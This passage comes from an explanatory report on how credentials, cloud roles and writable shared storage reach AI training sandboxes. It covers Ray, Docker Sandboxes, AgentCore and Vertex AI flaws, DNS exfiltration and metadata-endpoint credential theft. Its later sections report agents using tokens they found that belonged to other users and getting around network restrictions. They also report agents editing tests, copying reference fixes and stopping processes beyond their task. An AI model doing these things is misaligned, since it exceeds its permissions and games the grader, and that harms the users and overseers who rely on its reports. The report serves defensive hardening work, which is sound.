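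Oligo detected a second campaign through the same route in early November 2025. By then, it counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but that figure doesn't show how many the attackers entered.

The ShadowRay victims had put Ray on the public internet. A careful training team would not do that, but a sandbox on the same cluster is already inside the network that Ray's developers ask operators to isolate. If nothing blocks the connection, model-written code has the same access to Ray that the ShadowRay attackers had.

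### What newer Ray releases changed

Anyscale still disputes the vulnerability, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a record in a public vulnerability database, carried that label when its maintainers updated it in August 2026. But Ray's developers have since added authentication in stages:

- Release 2.52.0 introduced an optional token for all of Ray's external and internal interfaces. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, recorded the fact that it was off by default as a vulnerability in its own right, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Anyscale recommended that users turn it on.
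- Release 2.59 turned the token on by default for clusters that a script starts on one machine. When an operator starts a cluster from the command line and no token exists, Ray 2.59 logs a warning and runs without authentication.
- Release 2.61 extends the default to every cluster, according to Ray's documentation. The main node then refuses to start without a token unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication.

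The difference between 2.59 and 2.61 matters for training because training clusters usually span many machines. A team on 2.59 that hasn't set up a token could wrongly assume that the new default protects its cluster. From 2.61, forgetting the token stops the cluster from starting, so the mistake is hard to overlook.

Ray's token is also weaker than the per-sandbox token in Sandman. Every machine and client in a Ray cluster shares the same token, and it doesn't expire. Ray stores it as plain text by default and sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Ray's developers describe the token as a supplement to network isolation, not a replacement for it.

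Ray's documentation recommends keeping the cluster token in a file, because other code can read an environment variable. But on Kubernetes, the tool that manages Ray clusters passes the token to Ray's containers in an environment variable. A separate sandbox pod doesn't receive that variable. If a framework runs the model's commands as child processes of a Ray worker, however, they normally inherit the worker's environment, and the agent gets a token for the whole cluster.

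Since release 2.55.0, an operator can instead use Kubernetes permissions to control who may use a Ray cluster. This avoids the single shared secret, but a sandbox's access to Ray then depends on its service account. An account without the necessary permission should get no access. If an administrator grants that permission to the default account, every sandbox that holds the account's token and has a network route to the Ray cluster can run code on it.

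## How do secrets and shared storage end up inside a sandbox?

Besides any Ray token, a trainer usually starts with environment variables that hold the keys it needs, such as one for the storage where it saves the model and another for its experiment-tracking service. If a framework runs the agent's commands as child processes of the trainer, the agent normally inherits all of those keys too.

A sandbox in its own pod doesn't inherit variables this way, but an engineer may copy them in. For example, a task might fail because the sandbox lacks one harmless setting, such as the address of a package mirror. Copying the trainer's whole environment is faster than finding the missing setting, and the extra keys can go unnoticed because they cause no errors.

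The clearest published case involves deployed agents. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's computer or in the cloud. Version 0.37.0 let developers connect to a sandbox over SSH, a protocol for remote command-line sessions, but those sessions forwarded environment variables such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` and `GH_TOKEN` from the developer's computer into the sandbox by default (Docker, 2026). Docker released a fix five days later, on 29 July, and developers now have to name each such variable they want to forward. A training team can apply the same rule, so that a new key given to the trainer stays out of the sandbox unless someone adds it to the list of permitted variables.

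When an agent prints a key, the output goes back to the model and the trainer records it as part of the rollout. The key can therefore end up in stored training data and remain there after the sandbox is deleted.

### Credential files and leftover tokens

Many command-line tools store their credentials in files in the user's home directory. An engineer can mount that directory inside the sandbox so that the tools work without a new login. The agent can then read every credential in it, including those for tools the task never uses.

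Project folders are another source. Developers often keep a project's keys in a file called `.env`. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which NVIDIA's AI red team published in January 2026, lists such files among the secrets that attackers look for on developers' machines. Any software that the agent installs can read them too. Docker describes an August 2025 attack called s1ngularity, in which malicious packages searched developers' computers for `.env` files, SSH keys and cloud settings. The packages also checked for an installed coding agent and used it to do the searching.

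Registry and repository tokens usually remain after a download. If someone clones a private Git repository using a URL that contains a token, Git saves the URL, including the token, in the repository's configuration file. Software-engineering tasks often include the repository's Git data, so a token left there while building a task image would be in every sandbox created from that image.

Logins for image registries can also end up inside a sandbox. NewReleases' *docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3*, a copy of Docker's notes for a test version, describes writing a registry login into a file inside the sandbox so that the agent could download private images. By August 2026, Docker's *Manage credentials* said that registry credentials stay on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. In the most restrictive setting, only the host can use the login to fetch images when it creates a sandbox. Reflection's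 nodes do much the same for its training sandboxes.

### Secrets in image layers

A container image is a stack of layers, each recording the file changes from a build step. If one step copies a key into the image and a later step deletes it, the later layer only marks the file as deleted, and the key remains in the earlier layer.

An agent in a running sandbox sees the combined result of all the image's layers, so it can't see a key that a later layer deleted unless it can download the image and open the layers separately. But it can read a key that nobody deleted, or one that the build saved as an environment variable.

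Researchers at the security company Flare found at least one exposed key in each of 10,456 images uploaded in November 2025 to Docker Hub, the largest public image registry. According to IBTimes UK's *Docker Hub Images Leak Auth Keys*, a common cause was a `.env` file in the image, and others were tokens written into Python code or configuration files. These were public images, and private training images could contain exposed keys more or less often.

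A training platform also has too many images for anyone to inspect by hand. Huang and colleagues counted 11,266 base images and 102,171 task workspaces for DeepSeek's containers in one week in early 2026. DeepSeek's microVMs shared only two base images that week, so a key in either one would have reached many sandboxes.

Someone who publishes a Docker image with a key in it has almost no time to correct the mistake. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 decoy images that contained working keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), bots had used 93% of the AWS keys from the first 100 images within five minutes. The bots read each image's build history to find the layers likely to contain credentials, downloaded only those layers, and almost never ran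 the image.

Removing a leaked key from a new version of the image is not enough, and the owner has to revoke it. Flare found that about a quarter of developers who had leaked a secret removed it, but in three-quarters of those cases they did not revoke the key. Limiting a key's permissions also helped in the Stony Brook experiment, where bots spent the balance of unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys but didn't use any of the restricted ones to generate text.

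### Snapshots and DeepSeek's build accounts

A snapshot saves the state of a sandbox so that the platform can restore it later. A disk snapshot includes files left by earlier commands, such as logs, caches and saved logins. A memory snapshot can also include a key that a program loaded but never wrote to disk.

DeepSeek's platform uses both kinds. When the scheduler interrupts a training job, the platform pauses the job's sandboxes. It pauses a microVM by saving its memory and shutting it down. The platform restores the saved state to the same sandbox, so the agent gains nothing new. But the platform's storage now has a copy of whatever was in memory, and someone with access to that storage may be able to read it.

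Disk snapshots are riskier because other sandboxes can start from them. When one of DeepSeek's agents builds a task environment, a snapshot of the sandbox's disk changes becomes the reusable environment. That snapshot may contain a download token or reference answer that the building agent needed but the agent in training should not have.

DeepSeek uses different accounts for agents that build environments and agents that work in them. It also cleans the sandbox's writable layer to keep reference answers out of packed environments. Huang and colleagues don't mention credentials as a target of this cleaning. It could remove a saved login if it covers the file that contains it, but it would not remove a key from the base image underneath.

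The separate accounts could limit the damage from a token that the cleaning misses. If the token belongs to an account used only for building, the team can revoke it after packing without interrupting training. Huang and colleagues don't say what each account can access or how often the cleaning finds anything, so it is hard to tell how much either measure helps.

### Writable shared storage

Shared storage can be dangerous even if the sandbox has no secrets. The node mounts the storage before the agent starts, so programs in the sandbox see an ordinary directory. If the directory is writable, deleting a file there deletes it for everyone who uses the storage.

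Teams share storage to avoid downloading the same packages or datasets for every rollout. Making that storage read-only can break ordinary tools. Python, for example, saves compiled files next to the source code, and Huang and colleagues list this as a reason strictly read-only mounts didn't suit their platform. Someone who sees such an error may fix it by making the shared directory writable.

In December 2025, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up the packages in an old repository on a personal computer. The agent ran a recursive delete command that also covered the user's home directory, and permanently erased the desktop, documents and stored passwords. @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026), a Japanese article, takes the case from a post by Docker, which sells sandboxes as protection against such accidents. The agent needed no credential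 because it ran with the user's own file permissions. In a training sandbox, the same command would normally destroy only temporary files, but it would also delete the contents of any writable shared directory in its path.

DeepSeek avoids the problem by keeping shared images read-only and giving each sandbox a writable layer on the node's local disk. The two appear as one filesystem inside the sandbox. When an agent deletes a shared file, only its own sandbox's layer records the deletion, so the file remains available to other sandboxes. DeepSeek chose local writes mainly because its shared storage handles small writes poorly, but the design also protects the shared files.

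Read-only access has to be enforced outside the sandbox. *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that left some host directories writable even though the operator had attached them as read-only. The product applied the restriction only inside the microVM, and the connection to the host still allowed writing.

Writable storage can also carry changes from one sandbox to the next. Docker Sandboxes 0.37.0 introduced a shared store for agent skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts. New sandboxes could write to it by default, and imported skills remained after a sandbox was deleted. If a training platform worked this way, one rollout could leave answers or broken files for later ones, and the later rollouts' scores would no longer measure independent attempts.

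### The container runtime's socket

A team may share the socket of the node's container runtime with a sandbox because a task needs several containers, such as a web application and its database. The agent can then control the node's other containers too.

Developers often run a command that removes stopped containers and unused images. Through the node's socket, that command would apply to the whole node and could damage other work. Pillar Security's July 2026 account of deployed coding agents lists the local Docker socket as one way an agent confined to a project folder can still affect the host.

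DeepSeek instead runs Docker inside the microVM for tasks that need it, with a separate writable disk for Docker's data. The agent can start and delete containers there, and those commands affect only its own sandbox.

### Adding the secret outside the sandbox

Sometimes a sandbox needs to use a service that requires a key. In LEGO-RL, for instance, the agent program runs inside the sandbox and has to call an inference server. For such cases, NVIDIA recommends "secret injection", which lets the agent use a service without having its key. NVIDIA's guidance is mainly about deployed coding agents that follow malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages, but the method works the same way in training.

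Docker Sandboxes does this with a proxy, a program on the host that handles the sandbox's web traffic:

1. The sandbox gets a placeholder instead of the real key.
2. The agent's software sends its request with the placeholder.
3. The proxy checks whether the request is going to a service for which it has a key.
4. If so, it puts the real key in the request and forwards it.

The software in the sandbox works normally, and an agent that prints its environment finds only the placeholder. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a similar system, in which code outside the sandbox adds the credentials.

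The proxy prevents the agent from copying the key, but the agent can still use it. If the proxy adds a GitHub token to the agent's requests and that token allows deleting a repository, the agent may be able to delete the repository too. Forwarding an SSH agent, a program that signs login requests with a private key, has the same limit, because processes in the sandbox can't read the key but can still request signatures made with it.

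Some settings also bypass the proxy. Docker warns that one option for OAuth, a common way to log in to web services, sends the real token into the sandbox. If a third-party agent logs in this way inside the sandbox, the token is stored there too.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

The proxy also has to send the key to the right place. Docker Sandboxes lets developers install agent kits, packages that configure an agent and list the services it needs. When a developer approves a third-party kit, Docker records the web domains that may receive each key. According to Docker's August 2026 documentation, the product asks the developer to approve again if a kit requests a domain outside that list.

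Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that this check was missing. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report based on a BleepingComputer article, later runs checked only that the developer had approved the service, not where the key was going. An attacker who controlled an update to a kit could change the destination to their own server. The proxy would then send them the real key without asking the developer, so the key would leak without ever having been inside the sandbox.

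The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. PCQuest reports that it affected 13 built-in services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated the leak with a test Anthropic credential, and the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

A victim would have had trouble finding the leak afterwards, because the product's log recorded that it had allowed the connection but not that the proxy had added a key to the request. Version 0.55.0 checks the destination against the domains approved for that type of credential, and treats an approval that lists no domains as if it didn't exist.

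The attack depended on a kit update, so an agent in training could not have carried it out just by running commands in its sandbox. But a training team that builds its own proxy could make the same mistake if a task's configuration file sets where a key is sent. The task's author, which may be another agent, could then redirect the key. The team can prevent this by keeping the list of approved destinations in the proxy's settings, where neither the sandbox nor the task files can change it.

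## What do hosted agent platforms expose by default?

A training team can rent sandboxes from a cloud provider, which maintains the machines and the isolation between customers. The team still chooses what identity each sandbox has, but it may accept whatever the provider's setup tool creates.

Amazon's Sandman team outgrew Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a managed product that runs code for AI agents. In explaining the move, Yan and colleagues don't mention security or whether the rented sandboxes held an AWS role.

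Sonrai Security, BeyondTrust and Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, have since published tests of AgentCore. Unit 42 also tested Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine. The researchers used agents and sandboxes they had set up themselves on platforms for deployed agents, so none of the results come from training or a real attack. All three companies sell security products and benefit when such findings look alarming, but AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's main result, and AWS documentation now describes the access that Sonrai found.

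### A role inside the microVM

AgentCore runs each session in its own microVM. According to AWS, a customer who creates a custom code interpreter chooses its network mode and the execution role that sets its AWS permissions. A metadata service inside the microVM provides the role's temporary credentials at the same address as the metadata endpoint on an ordinary AWS instance.

On a shared Kubernetes node, a sandbox that reaches the metadata endpoint gets credentials intended for the node. AgentCore deliberately gives credentials to the sandbox. They still count as inherited credentials if the customer attached the role to every sandbox and most tasks don't need it.

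Sonrai Security researcher Nigel Sood tested an interpreter in "sandbox" mode, which AWS described at the time as having no external network access. *Sandboxed to Compromised*, published by Sonrai in September 2025, explained that the interpreter could still list buckets in S3, AWS's storage service. It was calling S3's normal interface, so the microVM had to contain credentials for the role, and Sood found them in the metadata service. AWS had a text filter that rejected some code referring to the service, but it was inadequate.

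The credentials left the sandbox as ordinary command output, which the interpreter returns to whoever submitted the code. Sood then used them on another machine to call AWS services that the sandbox couldn't reach. Sandbox mode limited where the code could connect, but not what the role could do elsewhere.

AWS told Sonrai that this was expected behavior and that customers are responsible for the permissions they give the role. It also published a new documentation page, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that any code inside the microVM can read the role's credentials, whatever the network mode. Its example of a suitable role can only read and write objects in one named bucket. The page also advises giving the role no more permissions than the people who can use the interpreter, since they could use any extra permissions by running code in it.

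AWS's position is partly reasonable, since code that reads from S3 needs credentials and a customer who attaches a role intends the code to use it. But the original description of sandbox mode gave customers reason to think a broad role was safe there. Unit 42 claims, without giving figures, that users often attach highly privileged roles to sandboxed interpreters for this reason.

Sonrai Security adds that misuse would be hard to notice. By default, AWS doesn't log the calls that run code in an interpreter. It does log management actions taken with copied credentials, but under the interpreter's identity, where they can blend in with normal use.

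### Which services need a role

Four AgentCore services deliver credentials this way, according to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*. Only some of them require the customer to attach a role.

| Service | What runs in the microVM | Execution role |
|---|---|---|
| Code Interpreter | Code and shell commands that an agent or user submits | Optional |
| Browser | A web browser that an agent controls | Optional |
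| Runtime | The customer's own agent program | Required |
| Harness | An agent program that AWS manages, built on Runtime | Required |

A code interpreter without a role has no role credentials for the model's code to find. BeyondTrust recommends this setup when the work doesn't need AWS, which is true of most coding tasks. A team that runs the whole agent program inside the sandbox, as LEGO-RL does, would probably need Runtime instead. Runtime requires a role, so the team could only limit what that role allows.

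BeyondTrust also found that a single AWS permission lets its holder run shell commands as root inside an existing Runtime or Harness microVM. These commands bypass the agent program and its safety rules and can read the credentials of the agent's role. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes this permission. If a training sandbox's role had that policy and the sandbox could reach AWS's control plane, model-written code could obtain the role credentials of other agents in the same account. BeyondTrust notes that this works only for agents set to accept AWS identities, not for those that require a separate login token.

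### Changes to the metadata service

In November 2025, Unit 42 reported to AWS that AgentCore's metadata service answered requests without the session token that version 2 of the protocol requires. This made little difference for Code Interpreter, which is meant to run code from users or models. It mattered more for Runtime, because an outsider could exploit a flaw in an agent program to relay a request to the metadata service and obtain the role's credentials.

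Since 14 February 2026, newly deployed agents on Runtime accept only version 2 of the metadata service. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes a setting that customers have to turn on to require it for older agents. Code Interpreter and Browser also accept only version 2 for customers new to AgentCore, but accept both versions by default for other customers. As on an ordinary AWS instance, requiring version 2 doesn't stop an agent from querying the metadata endpoint from inside its own sandbox.

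Unit 42 also found that the metadata included a credential belonging to AWS, a signed link for writing to one location in an AWS-owned storage bucket. AWS confirmed that its software uses the link to upload logs and that the link works only for that purpose. The customer had not asked for this access and could not have removed it by choosing a role with fewer permissions, but the link's narrow scope left little to misuse.

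### The starter toolkit's role

AWS provides a starter toolkit, a command-line tool for deploying agents to AgentCore. It can create the execution role automatically, as AWS's *Runtime Permissions* explains. In April 2026, Unit 42 published an analysis of that role and found that its permissions covered the whole account, not just the new agent. An agent with the role could:

- read and alter the stored memories of every other agent;
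- run code in every code interpreter, using that interpreter's own role;
- download any container image from the account's registry, including images for unrelated workloads;
- start any other agent.

To read another agent's memory, an agent also needs the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. Unit 42 downloaded the other agent's image and found the identifier in a file inside it. Access to images therefore weakened the protection on memories, even though access to each looks like a separate permission.

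BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes the toolkit's default role differently. It lists read access to every S3 bucket in the account, full access to DynamoDB databases, and access to every password and key stored in Secrets Manager. The two companies may have examined different versions of the role, or each may have listed only part of it. Both sets of permissions go far beyond what a coding task needs.

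The role could reach a training sandbox through ordinary reuse. An AWS role lists the services that may use it, and a single entry covers AgentCore's Code Interpreter, Runtime and Gateway, which connects agents to tools. BeyondTrust points out that this makes it easy to give an interpreter a role meant for another part of AgentCore. For example, an engineer might try out the platform with the toolkit, then attach the resulting role to the interpreter that will run rollouts. Training would work normally, but each sandbox would have a role that can read storage across the account.

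AWS told Unit 42 that roles created this way "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation. It now directs toolkit users to a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI. AWS gives a similar warning about the policies the CLI creates, which it intends for development and testing. For anything else, it recommends a custom policy with only the necessary permissions.

That warning also applies to training runs, which execute large amounts of untrusted code, often in an account that also holds datasets and model files. Choosing a role for a training run needs at least as much care as choosing one for a production system. A training team could easily miss this, because training has no customers and engineers may think of it as development and keep the default role.

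### Name lookups in sandbox mode

Sandbox mode's network isolation was also incomplete. AWS had advertised "complete isolation with no external access", but BeyondTrust found that an interpreter could still look up any public domain name. A lookup reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so the name can carry a little data out of the sandbox and the answer can carry some back in. BeyondTrust used this channel to control a sandbox and retrieve test files that it had placed in S3 and that the interpreter's role could read.

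Reading the role's credentials and sending data out are separate steps, and each makes the other more serious. A sandbox with no role has little to send beyond its own task files, and one with a powerful role but no way to send data out can use that role only on the services it can reach. An interpreter in sandbox mode could have both a role and a way to send data out.

AWS took more than seven months to close the path for good:

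| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the problem |
| 4 September | AWS reproduced it |
| 1 November | AWS deployed a fix, which it had withdrawn by 17 November |
| 23 December | AWS decided to change the documentation and leave the behavior as it was |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |
| 15 April | AWS closed the path |

Before the final fix, AWS said publicly that its services were operating as expected and that sandbox mode needed name lookups for S3 to work. But AWS had rated the problem 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and it later restricted the lookups while keeping S3 working. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirmed that outside names no longer resolve, but S3 remains reachable by design, including buckets outside the customer's account. Sandbox mode therefore still isn't completely isolated, and AWS now promises only "limited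 external network access".

AWS recommends VPC mode for complete isolation, which connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. Its automated compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter in public or sandbox mode.

How safe VPC mode is depends on the network rules a team adds. VPC mode can give the interpreter access to private databases and internal APIs, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*. If a team attaches its sandboxes to the trainer's network without restricting traffic, model-written code may be able to reach the Ray ports and other internal services that sandbox mode would block.

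### Google's default identity

Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine hosts agents that customers build. Around the end of March 2026, Unit 42 reported that an agent on the platform ran by default with the credentials of a service agent, a service account that Google manages so that one of its products can work with a customer's resources.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes deploying an agent with a tool that requested the account's credentials from the metadata endpoint. The credentials gave permission to list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project (Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources), even if the customer had never granted the agent access to those buckets.

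The same credentials also gave access to some of Google's own systems. Unit 42 downloaded private container images that form the core of the hosting service, and it could list others it hadn't known about. An ordinary customer account could not open the repositories that held these images. Unit 42 also read deployment files in a separate project that Google manages for each hosted agent. One file named a restricted internal bucket, but the credentials did not open it.

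The credentials also carried broad OAuth scopes by default. Scopes determine which Google services a token can be used with, and these included Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Unit 42 did not gain access to anyone's email, because a program also needs permission for the data itself, which Google did not grant by default. Unit 42 still objected to the scopes because customers couldn't narrow them, which left one less barrier if someone later made a mistake in the permissions.

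Unit 42 wrote the malicious tool itself, so its test shows what code on the platform could do but doesn't measure how often an agent would try such an attack. The storage permissions Unit 42 lists are read-only. An agent could have used them to leak a training team's datasets or saved models, but the findings don't show that it could have deleted these files.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the service uses. It recommended that customers replace the default service account with their own, which they can limit to the permissions the agent needs. Google also confirmed that the default account could not alter the production images, so an attacker could not use it to plant code in other customers' agents. Unit 42 also mentions a change to the deployment process, but doesn't report that Google reduced the default account's permissions.

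On AgentCore, the customer attaches the role, and the broad permissions come from an optional setup tool. On Agent Engine, Google supplied the identity and its broad permissions by default. Both providers' main remedy is for the customer to choose a narrower identity, which doesn't help teams that keep the defaults.

### A separate kernel does not mean a separate identity

In these demonstrations, the researchers obtained credentials that the platforms made available to code running inside the sandbox. None of the demonstrations involved escaping from a microVM, and BeyondTrust praises AgentCore's isolation as stronger than that of other hosted agent vendors.

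Sandman, by contrast, has weaker isolation but stronger identity protection. Its containers share the node's kernel, and Yan and colleagues report that the containers don't restrict which system calls model-written code can make. But a guarded pod holds no cluster token and can't reach the metadata endpoint. The table compares the two systems with and without their identity protections.

| Sandbox | Kernel | AWS credentials available to model-written code |
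|---|---|---|
| AgentCore interpreter with a role | Its own | The role's credentials |
| AgentCore interpreter without a role | Its own | No role credentials |
| Sandman pod without the outbound guard | Shared with the node | Probably the node's credentials |
| Sandman pod with the outbound guard | Shared with the node | None through the metadata endpoint |

In a guarded Sandman pod, an agent would probably need to exploit a flaw in the kernel or the container software to get the node's credentials. A microVM makes such an escape much harder, but it doesn't stop an agent from using a credential that is already inside. For example, an agent on AgentCore with the starter toolkit's role could use that role by running a script that calls AWS.

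A team that needs both stronger isolation from the node and outbound network protection has to set up each one. Amazon's team couldn't simply run Sandman's pods in microVMs, because microVMs need either physical servers or support for running one virtual machine inside another. It also considered gVisor, which places a software kernel between the sandbox and the node. But gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that the outbound guard uses, so adopting it could have weakened the network protection.

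A hosted interpreter without a role has a separate kernel and no AWS identity. It would suit most software-engineering tasks if it could run their images, but AgentCore's interpreter could not run them when Amazon's team used it.

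## Why would an agent in training use access it was not given?

An agent that is fixing a software bug might use a cloud role or an internal service that its task never mentions. It might do so by mistake, for example by running a command that affects more than it expected. It might also search its surroundings for anything that gets its patch past the tests. An agent in training may also have been rewarded for a similar shortcut before, which makes it more likely to take one again.

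### Ordinary mistakes

Some of the damage on DeepSeek's platform, which serves both training and evaluation, came from agents that were doing their tasks badly. One agent was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine in a security exercise, but it ran the attack commands in its own container by mistake and crashed the kernel. Another ran a command that prints the same text forever, and the platform's recording of the output grew to tens of gigabytes. Huang and colleagues saw no deliberate attempt to cause damage in these cases, or in the text search that crashed a kernel.

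One kernel crash can end every rollout in a node's ordinary containers, and a DeepSeek node can hold up to 3,200 of them.

None of these agents used a credential. If an agent had one, an equally simple mistake could affect systems beyond the node. Anthropic's system cards, which report on each model's testing and risks, include examples from its own staff's use of the models. The Claude Opus 4.6 card (2026) reports that the model once thought a process it had started was broken, and stopped every process its user had running on that system. The card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview (2026), describes a similar mistake on a larger scale by an early version of that model. A researcher asked it to end one evaluation, and it took down all similar evaluations that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

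In both cases the agent had permission to do far more than its user had asked. An inherited role creates the same problem in a training sandbox, where the agent may use the role without noticing.

### Searching for anything that passes the tests

The trainer scores a coding agent on whether its patch passes the tests. An agent that finds the answer somewhere earns the same score as one that works it out, and a sandbox has many places to look.

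DeepSeek's agents looked for leftover answers, scanned the network for package mirrors, and read the logs of the program that runs their commands. They also tried to replace the sandbox's shell, which that program uses, to get past checks or add commands to later sessions. The agent that forced DeepSeek's filesystem to shut down was looking for an answer in files that the platform had recently protected. Agents also downloaded existing code through services that supply Go packages, or installed newer package releases in case these already did what the task asked for. Agents that are allowed to install packages may therefore be able to download the answer.

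Two teams have published rates for this kind of behaviour in training. *LEGO-RL* reports how often an open coding model took shortcuts before its developers added defences. Anthropic's rates come from an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview.

| Behaviour in training | Model | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the repository's history, which can contain the fix | Open coding model | 4.6–20.5% |
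| Edits the test files | Open coding model | 2.4–19.4% |
| Downloads the reference fix | Open coding model | 1.9% |
| Gains more access inside its environment after a block | Claude Mythos Preview | About 0.2% of episodes |
| Tries to get around network restrictions | Claude Mythos Preview | About 0.05% of episodes |
| Succeeds in getting around them | Claude Mythos Preview | About 0.01% of episodes |

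These rates don't show which model is better behaved, because the open model worked on coding tasks whose answers were often within reach, while Anthropic's figures cover all kinds of training episodes, including many that offered no such shortcut. Anthropic's reviewers also relied on another model to summarize and rate the transcripts, so they could have missed some cases.

When Mythos Preview got onto the internet during training, it downloaded data that let it skip part of the task. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete the task.

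### Credentials that agents found

The clearest examples of agents using other people's credentials come from deployed agents, again inside Anthropic. A user asked Opus 4.6 to open a pull request (a proposal to merge code) on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system and found a personal access token that someone had misplaced. It used the token even though it knew the token belonged to a different user.

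In another case, Opus 4.6 needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the machine where it was running and used it to post a question to a bot in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic notes that staff had intentionally given the model broad permissions on that machine, which makes this case less clear-cut than the GitHub one.

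Staff deliberately withheld credentials for messaging, source control and Anthropic's model service from early versions of Mythos Preview, but the models obtained them, in several cases from the memory of other running programs. Deleting a key from a sandbox's files and environment variables may therefore not be enough to keep it from an agent if another program in the sandbox still has it in memory.

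Automated monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's completions. They were most common when the model lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or bug blocked its work. If agents in training behave the same way, they are more likely to look for other access in a faulty sandbox than in a working one. A missing dependency or a broken mirror would then be a security concern as well as a cause of wasted rollouts.

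Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to complete their users' tasks and had no hidden goal. It says it changed the training with these incidents in mind, and that nearly all of them involved earlier versions of the model. But its system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals suggests that it recognizes these actions as transgressive while it takes them.

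### Telling the agent not to

A clear instruction helps, though the results differ between experiments. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) evaluated models on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. The models that cheated kept trying to pass the tests but stopped following the specification. When the researchers added one sentence stating the rule, the cheating disappeared in every model tested.

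Anthropic got a weaker result with impossible coding tasks. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of them with minimal instructions and on 23% when the prompt told it not to hard-code answers and to report unreasonable tasks. Both results come from evaluations that involved no real credentials. During the training of Mythos Preview, some agents did get around real restrictions, and Anthropic found that prompts asking the model not to do this didn't always work.

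An instruction is therefore worth including, but a training team can't rely on it to protect a role that could delete machines.

### How training strengthens a shortcut

Reinforcement learning can make a rare shortcut common because the reward usually depends only on the result. In *LEGO-RL*, the reward for a rollout is

r = V(s),

where s is the final state of the repository and V is the test program, which returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Nothing in this formula describes what the agent did along the way, so two rollouts that end with the same files get the same reward.

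Suppose an agent tries to fix the same bug in eight rollouts, and six fail. In the seventh, it finds the error in the code and corrects it. In the eighth, it finds a credential in its sandbox, uses it to open a private repository containing the official fix, and copies the fix. Both patches pass the grader's tests.

The trainer then converts each reward into an advantage, which *LEGO-RL* calculates by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successful rollouts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures get about −0.58.

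Next, the trainer adjusts the model so that actions from rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely. REINFORCE, a basic training method, applies this adjustment to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote during the rollout, so the command that found the credential gets the same weight in the update as the edit that fixed the bug. The updated model is then slightly more likely to look for credentials on similar tasks. If some of those searches also succeed, the next update increases that likelihood again.

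The size of the push depends on how many attempts in the group pass:

| Passing attempts out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a shortcut most strongly when the attempt that uses it is the only one in its group to pass. This is most likely on tasks the model can't yet solve honestly, where an agent also has the most reason to look for help. Once every attempt passes, the advantage is zero and the group no longer changes the model. An attempt that finds a credential but produces a failing patch gets a negative advantage, so training reinforces only the access that helps the agent pass.

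Running the tests in a clean second sandbox, as Amazon's Sandman service does, stops an agent from tampering with them but doesn't detect a patch copied from the official fix, because the copied patch contains the same text as an honest one. Huang and colleagues also conclude that checks on the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved a task as intended. The trainer would need evidence of how the agent reached its solution, such as a record of its commands and network connections.

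Using that evidence in the reward could also teach the agent to hide its intent. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites earlier research in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning could have this effect. Blocking the route avoids this problem because the shortcut never earns a reward.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried, unprompted, to retrieve the official fixes from a repository's history. The developers blocked these attempts throughout training and gave the model a warning each time. When they later removed the block, its score fell slightly. They think the model had never learned to use the shortcut well, so its attempts worked less often than ordinary problem-solving. This fits the idea that rewards teach models to use such shortcuts, but showing it directly would have required training a second model without the block.

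### Network activity that earned no reward

Agents in training can also do things unrelated to their score. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trained a coding agent called ROME. The first warning came when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

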